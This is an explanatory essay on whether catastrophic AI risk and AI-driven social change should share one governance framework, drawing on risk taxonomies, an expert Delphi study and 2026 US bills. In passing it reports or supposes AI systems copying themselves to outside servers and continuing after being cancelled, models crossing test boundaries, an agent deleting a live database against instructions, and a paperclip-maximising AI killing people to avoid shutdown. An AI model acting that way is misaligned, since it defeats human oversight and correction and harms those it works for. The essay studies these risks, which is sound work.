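# Whether catastrophic AI risk and AI-driven social change should be governed in one framework

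## What would be governed, and what counts as one framework

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes statutes, treaties, technical standards, the public bodies that test systems or fine companies, and many voluntary practices within companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has a checklist for judging a country's readiness that also serves as a fair inventory of the field. The checklist covers law and policy, institutions, standards, evaluation, compliance, incident reporting, capacity building and international cooperation.

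Governments worry that AI could cause a sudden catastrophe, for example if a system escapes its developer's control or helps someone build a weapon. They also worry about slower changes to work, the distribution of power and democratic life. Researchers have argued since the late 2010s over how the two concerns relate, and in 2026 the US Congress had to start deciding whether one framework should govern both.

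Much of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas older systems did one job. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because a regulator can measure that before anyone uses the model. The World Internet Conference defines them by capability instead and sets no fixed number. It also says the boundary changes with the tools and permissions that people give a model. That seems right, because a model with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model in a chat window cannot.

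### The two concerns

Catastrophic technical failure means very large, usually sudden harm that comes from an AI system's capabilities or behavior. "Failure" is a slightly awkward word because a model that helps a terrorist may be working perfectly, and what fails is the safeguards around it.

A person with little training could follow an AI model's instructions to make and release a pathogen. This has not happened, but developers already plan around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) states that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, still hold novices back.

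Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. An example would be an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, that copies itself to servers its developer does not own and keeps running after the developer cancels the job. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for this. The World Internet Conference has since cited accounts, published by OpenAI and Anthropic in July and August 2026, of frontier models crossing the intended boundaries of test environments and affecting real systems. Crossing such a boundary still falls well short of loss of control. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked for a pause in code changes. The platform responded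 by separating development databases from live ones, the kind of correction people can make while they still have control.

Societal transformation means broad change in work, wealth, power, public debate or democratic institutions that comes from the use of AI, even when the systems work as intended. For example, if AI systems could do bookkeeping, customer support and first drafts of legal documents well and cheaply, and employers stopped hiring juniors, millions of people could lose their route into a profession with no malfunction for engineers to fix.

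The evidence that this has begun is only suggestive. According to Bank of Korea figures reported by the World Internet Conference, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the earlier evidence, but saw signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

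Handing public decisions to AI systems is a less conspicuous case. A benefits office might let a model decide who receives support, with officials signing off on the results. The model may well be more accurate than the officials were. After some years, though, nobody in the office can explain a refusal or has the confidence to overturn one. Psychologists call part of this automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

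Harm of this sort is often a structural risk, one that arises from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a question paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), gives the example of widespread, irreversible addiction to a technology that no one in particular is responsible for developing. Small effects may also add up. The World Internet Conference describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which an AI tutor that gave answers on request improved students' practice work. Once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used AI tools.

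The term "systemic risk" regularly causes confusion because its meaning varies between documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, and job losses are a standard example. In the EU's AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which may concern health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

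### Four levels of joining

"Framework" is a loose word, and people use it for anything from a ministerial speech to an enforceable rule. A joint framework, one that covers both concerns, can join them at any of four levels:

- A shared strategy is a plan or statement of policy that treats both concerns as the government's business. It directs officials and perhaps money, and it binds no company.
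- A shared legal text is one statute or treaty with provisions on both. The provisions may sit in separate chapters and have little in common except a title.
- A shared regulator is one body that supervises and enforces in both areas.
- A shared duty with one threshold is the tightest form. The law places a single obligation, say to assess and reduce serious risks, on everyone above a single line, and the obligation covers pathogens and job losses alike. The line might be an amount of training compute or a number of users.

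Sharing one level does not always mean sharing another. One agency can enforce several statutes, so a country may give both problems the same regulator without covering them in the same text. A shared duty requires a shared text, because legislators have to write the duty down somewhere. A shared strategy does not commit anyone to sharing anything further down the list.

Existing proposals tend to join the two concerns at a general level. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and structural risks in one scheme but handles them differently. It prescribes long monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, and testing before release, capability thresholds and a means of shutdown for harms that would be hard to reverse. The Singapore paper goes somewhat further, calling for warning signs and thresholds that governments fix in advance. It lists job loss alongside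 computing power and demonstrations of dangerous abilities, but this single list still has many thresholds.

A country can cover catastrophic risk and social change in one AI strategy but assign them to separate laws and enforcement bodies. In the invented country of Varland, the government publishes a national AI strategy that promises to prevent AI catastrophes and to manage AI's effects on work and public life. Parliament then passes two laws. Under the Model Safety Act, any developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power must test whether it helps with pathogens or resists shutdown, and a new safety institute can block its release. Under the Work and Public Decisions Act, any employer that replaces more than fifty workers with AI in a year must give notice and pay for retraining, and every public agency must keep an official who can overturn an automated decision.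 The labour inspectorate and an ombudsman enforce the second act. A hospital that has never trained a model has duties only under that act.

Varland's prime minister can truthfully say the country has one framework, because it has a single strategy. A critic can truthfully deny it, because there are two texts, with separate enforcers and different thresholds. Suppose one Varlander supports a single framework, meaning that somebody in government should keep both concerns in view. Another opposes one, meaning that a count of computing operations should not decide who owes what to a redundant bookkeeper. Both could vote for Varland's arrangement. Some of the public dispute probably comes from such differences in meaning, though by no means all of it.

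### How the division arose

People have treated catastrophic AI risk and AI-driven social change as rival concerns since before most AI law existed. In the late 2010s, researchers began to sort AI problems into "near-term" ones, such as data privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, and "long-term" ones, which mostly meant the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) traced how the labels came to stand for two camps, which Seth Baum had named "presentists" and "futurists". The near-term side called the other's worries overblown and a distraction, while some on the long-term side thought their problems mattered far more than any others.

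Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels conflated four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. People who disagreed about one of these often argued about another. For instance, Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, and Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon.

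The old labels also don't match the two concerns defined above. An injustice that present-day algorithms entrench could shape a society for generations, so it is near-term if judged by when it begins but long-term if judged by how long its effects last. AI help with a pathogen would have seemed a distant and speculative worry in 2018, but by 2025 it was a reason to add safeguards to products on sale.

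People also disagreed about whether the two camps competed for money and talent. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, denied that they did. It said each camp drew on its own growing pool of resources, with little overlap, and argued that the two lines of work attracted different kinds of people.

The dispute became public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The press release also called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering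 from AI, but the statement, which circulated more widely, did not mention them.

Critics responded immediately. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the statement "self-serving hype". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the same institute and the linguist Emily Bender contrasted wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography with what they regarded as imaginary scenarios. They also raised concerns about societal transformation, warning that giving authority to automated systems disempowers the poor and intensifies the policing of Black and Indigenous families.

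The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue for research on AI ethics, issued a milder response within weeks. In a statement that did not mention extinction, it asked policymakers to use the tools that already existed for making technology safer. More than 250 people eventually signed, including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of extinction talk, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so there was some agreement between the camps.

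Others tried to resolve the dispute through ordinary risk management. A chemical company plans both for a spill next month and for the possibility that its whole business becomes untenable, and its directors see no contradiction. By the same reasoning, a government can address biased public services and runaway AI at the same time, in proportion to the risk each poses. Proponents acknowledged that this would not satisfy some critics, who think that even listing extinction in a table of likelihoods and impacts concedes too much.

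Experiments can partly test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about existential threats, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity for catastrophe without consistently lowering their concern about immediate harms. In one study, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger follow-up. This is decent evidence about members of the public who have just read headlines, but the critics were mostly concerned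 with how ministers and research funders divide their attention, which the experiments did not test.

Papers on AI safety and AI ethics now rarely engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers counted as radical confrontation, while 59 tried to bridge the two fields critically. The 95.4% figure needs some care, since a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention the other field.

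The two concerns reached Congress together in 2026, when legislators could cite test incidents for one and employment figures for the other. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills across both chambers by September. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, made the question of a single framework more pressing. In June two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft went further, combining a duty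 of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

If states remain free to legislate, Congress can write a narrow law on catastrophe and leave jobs and public decisions to them. If the federal law also blocks state laws, anything it omits in the blocked area may have no rule at all, so its drafters must decide how much of societal transformation to cover. Not everyone in Congress wanted a single text. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on one Wednesday that autumn, a House Democrat proposed a draft to help people harmed by AI systems sue the developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks.

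## Whether the two kinds of risk can be told apart

A legislature that writes one law on catastrophe and another on social change has to decide where each subject ends. Often that is easy. Instructions for making a pathogen fall on one side, and an accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees falls on the other. Four cases in between give more trouble:

- A model sways an election. Millions of voters ask the same chatbot about the candidates, and its answers favour one of them.
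- A leader seizes power with AI. A president who has lost an election uses AI systems to do the work of officials and soldiers who would have refused to help.
- Job losses weaken workers' political leverage. A strike matters less to an employer who can carry on without the strikers, and the government then has less reason to listen to them.
- People lose influence step by step, although no AI system ever rebels. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper.

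*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument about gradual disempowerment. Economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent, which gives ordinary people power over them. Workers can walk out, customers can buy elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in all these roles, these checks may all weaken together. A government that drew its revenue from automated firms and kept order with automated police might keep holding elections for decades, but it would have little to lose by ignoring what voters wanted.

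A line between the two concerns could follow the cause of a harm, the course it takes, or the remedy it calls for.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both terms in *Thinking About Risks From AI* but argued that they left a good deal out. Misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly with intent to harm. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which changed incentives cause harm without a malfunction or a culprit. Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped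 cause the First World War.

Under this scheme, the cause of a harm is accident or misuse if better behavior by one person, such as a more careful engineer or a better-motivated user, would have made the harm much less likely. The cause is structural if the risk would have stayed about the same.

Job losses are structural by this test, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement among their own examples. An employer who refuses to automate may lose business to competitors that automate. Gradual disempowerment is structural for the same reason.

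The election case could fall into any of three categories, depending on the facts. If a foreign government planted the slant, it is misuse. If the slant came unintentionally from the training data, it is an accident. If the answers are fair but half the country now gets its picture of politics from one product, any harm is structural. The list of risks that Saeri and colleagues used divides the case in much the same way, with separate entries for deliberate influence campaigns, inadvertently false information and the loss of a shared reality.

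Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and AI that can replace those people removes an obstacle for every would-be autocrat. The seizure of power is therefore more than one president's misuse of AI, because the obstacle would still be gone for others if this president were stopped.

Such mixtures are common. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit at the time. The crash was an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a way of looking at any harm, alongside misuse and accident. *Clarifications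 about structural risk from AI* notes that one could still define a category of risks with especially important structural causes, but that its boundaries would be vague.

Accident and misuse also overlap. A company that releases a model it had reason to distrust intends no harm, but "accident" sounds too forgiving. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between the two. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The overlap matters little here, because a negligent release and a malicious use can both lead to catastrophic technical failure.

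Nuclear deterrence is a bigger problem for the scheme. It depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. AI that analyzes sensor data could help one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, and the threatened state might then fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. The fighting need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give this as a leading example of a structural risk, yet it could end in sudden catastrophe. A law that treated "structural" as another word for slow social change would put nuclear war in the same category as the loss of bookkeeping jobs.

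### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, looks instead at how a disaster unfolds. Existential risk here means the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk is that superintelligent AI causes either outcome through an abrupt, large-scale event. In the best-known illustration, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over factories and power supplies to increase production, and kills people because they might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

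Kasirzadeh's main scenario for accumulation is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automated trading has made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people don't trust official information enough for order to be restored, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

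This scenario contains both concerns, since years of social change determine how much damage a sudden technical attack can do. The accumulating threats also include laboratories using AI to develop deadlier pathogens, which most people would class as a catastrophic risk, so "accumulative" doesn't just mean "societal".

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but it gives less reason to think the collapse would be permanent, especially since most economies recovered from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, and answers that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring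 and simulations. This leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which an official would need to know to act on the theory.

The hypotheses fit the four cases rather badly, partly because both concern only existential risk. Neither a swayed election in one country nor a weaker labour movement is an existential catastrophe, though each could add to the disruptions that accumulate into one. A seizure of power is abrupt, and it could be decisive if the new regime gained permanent control of the world. It would not need a superintelligence, but Kasirzadeh allows that narrower systems with extreme capabilities could also cause decisive catastrophes.

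Gradual disempowerment closely resembles accumulation but does not quite meet its definition, which requires a trigger and a collapse. People could lose their say over the economy and the state while basic services kept running and output grew every year, perhaps without any single disastrous event.

### Changing the model or changing institutions

A legislator may care more about what would prevent a harm than about how it begins. If risks are classified by what would prevent them, a risk is technical if changes to the model or the safeguards around it would prevent most of the harm. For example, developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A risk is institutional if it would remain even with a model that did exactly what its developer and user wanted, so preventing it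 depends on measures such as competition policy, labour protections or electoral law.

Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that safeguards on models can in principle reduce many risks at once, because a single model can write malware, disinformation and weapons advice. But they say such safeguards cannot resolve the structural dynamics behind concentrated power and inequality, which arise from markets and the distribution of gains. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the same work, says more cautiously that guardrails on models alone may not be enough and that institutional measures may have to work alongside technical ones.

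The more cautious wording suits the election and the seizure of power. A developer can test a chatbot for political slant and correct it, but that doesn't help if the problem is that everyone relies on a single chatbot for information, even a fair one. A model can refuse to help plan a coup, but that safeguard lasts only until the person seizing power can order the developer to remove it, so courts and armed forces also have to resist the seizure.

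Job losses are at the other extreme, because they happen when the model does what the employer paid for. A version that couldn't do bookkeeping would just be a worse product. Developers could do a little about gradual disempowerment, perhaps by training models to hand contested decisions back to people, but an agency in a hurry could buy a model that didn't.

| Case | Cause | Course | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
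| A model sways an election | Accident, misuse or structure, depending on the facts | Neither by itself; may add to accumulation | Model and institutions |
| A leader seizes power with AI | Misuse that structural change makes easier | Decisive if global and permanent | Model and institutions |
| Job losses weaken workers' leverage | Structure | Neither by itself; may add to accumulation | Institutions |
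| Gradual disempowerment | Structure | Close to accumulative, but with no trigger or collapse | Mainly institutions |

Of the four cases, only job losses are clearly societal transformation. Gradual disempowerment has the same kind of cause as job losses and much the same remedy, but it could end in a loss as grave and permanent as a takeover by a rogue system. The other two cases fall partly into both categories, however the categories are defined.

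Remedy is probably the most practical of the three criteria, because it allows a case to be divided. Testing a chatbot for slant and limiting what campaigns may do with it are different jobs, and nobody has to decide which is the "real" answer to election interference. But the criterion does not separate problems that need government from problems that engineers can handle alone. The technical fix for Uber's car was to turn the brake back on, and the engineers had reasons not to. Saeri and colleagues describe the same pressure among AI developers, where a company that slows down to add safeguards bears the cost while everyone benefits. Kasirzadeh proposes institutional remedies for both kinds of existential risk, with central controls like those on nuclear weapons for decisive risks and a network of sector-by-sector monitors for accumulative ones.

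### Whether AI safety should cover every harm

Some philosophers would rather not separate the two kinds of risk, at least in research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased algorithms and surveillance then counts as fully as work on rogue AI. They argue mainly against the Catastrophic Conception, which reserves the term "AI safety" wholly or largely for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

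Their argument starts from the premise that the borders of a field influence what researchers read, whom funders support and which experts politicians consult. This is hard to dispute, and it fits well with the fact that safety and ethics researchers almost never engage with each other's work.

They then propose that a definition of the field should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help to reduce harm from AI. These are sensible aims for researchers, but a regulator would also want the definition to specify what its staff should not regulate.

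The next premise is that AI safety research is better described as harm reduction than as preventing catastrophe. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Studies of how models withstand attack or process information internally have no special connection to extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text they learned from. This is their best evidence, and it shows that the two concerns share some causes and tools, although the overlap is mostly with harms caused by the text a model produces. A similar technical link between bomb-making instructions and a trade union's bargaining power is hard to find.

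The last premise is that the broad definition would lead to less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm it expects them to prevent with one that considers only future catastrophes. They argue that the second community does worse because it automatically gives low priority to some useful projects and ignores some useful experts. They conclude that any other way of setting priorities would also do worse than ranking by expected harm prevented.

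They anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention under the broad definition. They reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and that the community would still put it first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. If it doesn't, they think it never deserved that priority, and they suspect this is the case.

This answer assumes that people can see which work prevents the most harm. A community that always picks the most useful project will do best more or less by definition, but real funders have to guess which project that is, and some guesses are easier to check than others. Funders can count wrongful arrests before and after a change to a face-recognition system, but they cannot count the pandemics that a safeguard prevented. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to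 assess. Under a broad remit, funders might therefore shift money towards work on harms they can measure, and a separate budget for catastrophe could be a crude but reasonable protection against that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument does not settle how large the shift would be, which is an empirical question.

Even the Safety Conception leaves out part of societal transformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include economic harms and the private concentration of power, but they say that questions of power and legitimacy are not naturally described as harm reduction. If the benefits office that relies on a model makes fewer mistakes than its officials used to, claimants suffer less harm, but it is still fair to ask who gave the model the right to decide. Much of what people fear in gradual disempowerment is a similar problem of power and legitimacy.

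### What 272 experts judged

Perhaps the two kinds of risk can be separated by severity, though not by cause, course or remedy. On this view, catastrophic risks are those that might kill millions, while social change is serious but survivable. Saeri and colleagues, whose project is based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected evidence on whether specialists agree.

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries who worked in universities, companies, government and civil society. Each had at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI risk and governance. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Participants rated severity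 only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each of 24 risks, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" was defined separately for each of ten areas of harm. It could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, or global democratic collapse. An authoritarian takeover that was not global or permanent counted as "severe", one level lower.

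The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies added no new AI safeguards. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest (21.5%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%). The average was about 17% for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, 16.6% for competitive races between developers or states, about 14% for governance failure, and 12.8% for false information. Environmental harm also exceeded 10%, as did inequality and unemployment.

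The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The figure for competitive races fell to 7%, and for conflicting goals to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, while inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, were at 11% each. In the experts' view, some societal risks are about as likely to end in catastrophe as the threats usually called catastrophic, and they may be harder to reduce.

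This comparison depends heavily on the scale, though, which equates a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, even though the deaths are far worse. The loss is roughly a thousandth of annual world output, and economic disruption could cost that much without anything most people would call a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The 11% chance for unemployment and the 12% chance for weapons may therefore refer to events of very different severity.

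The categories overlap too. The researchers chose a list of 24 categories meant to be mutually exclusive, but they concede that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Some cases will also be hard to classify under a statute with only two categories.

Expert judgement of this kind shows what informed people believe and why, but not how often catastrophes will happen. Participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. Some nominated themselves, and people who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than others do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but some used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so the gap does not prove either group wrong. The order of the five worst risks means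 little, because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Adding the percentages together would also be a mistake, since one disaster could count under several headings.

The study is better evidence about priorities. When all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation, with dangerous capabilities just behind. The field as a whole takes both weapons and concentrated power seriously, but these totals don't show whether individual experts do. Those who chose weapons and those who chose concentrated power could be two separate groups.

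## The case for governing them together

Supporters of joint governance can agree that a pandemic and a hiring freeze are very different problems. They argue that catastrophic AI risk and AI-driven social change have common causes, that each makes the other harder to handle, that some harms don't fit clearly into either category, and that the public is entitled to decide how much danger to accept. One of these arguments can fail without weakening the others, and they don't all justify the same degree of integration.

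### Common causes

1. Competition pushes AI developers to release systems before anyone has made them safe or prepared for their effects on society.
2. Concentrated power lets a few companies pass the costs of both kinds of harm on to other people.
3. A government can reduce both kinds of harm at once by acting on these causes.
4. Therefore, a government should govern the two concerns together.

Two hypothetical companies sell bookkeeping software built on a frontier model. One sells an assistant that drafts entries for a clerk to approve. The other sells an agent that does the accounts overnight and pays the bills by itself. Customers prefer the agent because they can do without the clerk, so the first company soon drops its approval step. That one change puts the clerk out of work and gives a faulty or hijacked model direct access to the money.

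Bengio (2023) writes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that an AI system that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so a company seeking market dominance may sacrifice some safety. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already criticised the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people. They considered this pursuit dangerous and thought it tended to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite.

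Hardly anyone accepts responsibility for slowing AI development. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a circle in which AI companies say only the government can slow them, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say a race with China rules out stopping.

*A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), written for the US Democratic Party after the midterm elections, strongly states the second premise. Schneier and Sanders accuse a few trillion-dollar corporations of keeping the wealth that AI generates while everyone else bears the costs. Their platform would curb the power of these companies, build AI that works for everyone, and put people in charge of where it is used. They would start with data centres. States that receive federal energy and economic grants would have to make their cities sign binding agreements with developers, including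 a minimum annual payment for each megawatt-hour.

Such payments would cover some of the damage to local infrastructure. But a company that pays its full share for electricity can still release a model that helps with pathogens, so the third premise holds for only some measures against concentrated power.

A worse difficulty is that the two causes partly offset each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If they are right, breaking up a dominant company reduces concentration but creates rivals who may race harder. Licensing only three companies might slow the race but would make those three extremely powerful. Bengio himself raised this second danger, warning that licences and limits on the open distribution of very powerful systems could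 threaten democracy.

Supporters can reply that this is why somebody has to consider both. An official responsible only for preventing catastrophe would license the three companies, while one responsible only for competition would break them up. Bengio tried to avoid the choice by proposing a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies to develop AI that could defend people against rogue systems. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the laboratories, which would share their advances with one another. Their rules would forbid them to use the technology for military or economic dominance. If one country stopped being a democracy, the others would still have comparable AI. The weak point is that Bengio wanted to keep much of the research confidential so that attackers could not study it, which would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the laboratories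 were following their rules.

The reply makes a good case for a shared strategy but a much weaker one for a single law, because problems with a common cause may still need different treatment. Smoking causes lung cancer and house fires, and a tax on cigarettes reduces both, but hospitals treat the cancer and fire brigades put out the fires. One law could sensibly hold the measures that act on the cause itself, such as a limit on what AI agents may do without human approval. The argument does not require a shared regulator, or one threshold for pathogens and job losses.

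### Interaction

A benefits office that lets a model decide its cases could also hinder an emergency response. Suppose that after ten years a safety institute orders the office to switch the model off, because copies elsewhere have begun to evade correction. The off switch works, but nobody on the staff can still calculate a payment and a million claimants need to pay their rent, so the minister leaves the model running for another month.

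1. To prevent a catastrophe or recover from one, a country needs competent officials, trustworthy information, and courts and legislatures that can correct mistakes.
2. AI-driven social change can weaken all of these.
3. Measures against catastrophe can weaken them too, by giving a government or a few companies powers that are hard to take back.
4. Therefore, a government that plans for either concern alone will misjudge both.

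A person can accept the first premise without expecting a rogue superintelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They think institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of the three wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. The 2026 essay announces a new research organisation, so it offers a plan for studying resilience more than evidence about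 how much resilience helps.

Bengio makes the bolder claim that democracies are likely to make safer decisions about powerful AI. A dictator may act faster, but has nobody to correct a mistaken belief and worries more about staying in power than about harm to the population. Bengio compares dictators to machine-learning systems that settle on one interpretation of their data, and democracies to systems that weigh every plausible interpretation. The analogy is suggestive but only an analogy, and a parliament that spends two years weighing every interpretation may act too late.

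The second premise is easiest to see in the bodies that oversee AI. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that AI companies have far more resources than their regulators. The US government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh also argues that expert agencies were already suffering from capture, where an agency starts to serve the industry it should control. If AI makes a few companies richer and politically stronger, the agencies that should stop them from releasing a dangerous model may become weaker.

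A hypothetical case illustrates the third premise. Someone in Varland uses AI to start a disease outbreak, and parliament responds with an emergency law that lets the interior ministry read everyone's conversations with chatbots and choose which companies may train models. Both powers might help to prevent another outbreak, but access to the conversations would also let any later government identify people who had asked a chatbot how to organise a strike.

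Fear of catastrophe can make much larger concessions seem justified. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. This is the view of one anonymous person, though Teslo found such thinking common in San Francisco.

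Bengio's more recent paper, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), lists three kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. By this list, stopping terrorists from using AI is not enough to make a measure a success against catastrophe. If the measure works by putting all the most capable systems under one ministry, it reduces the first risk but increases the second.

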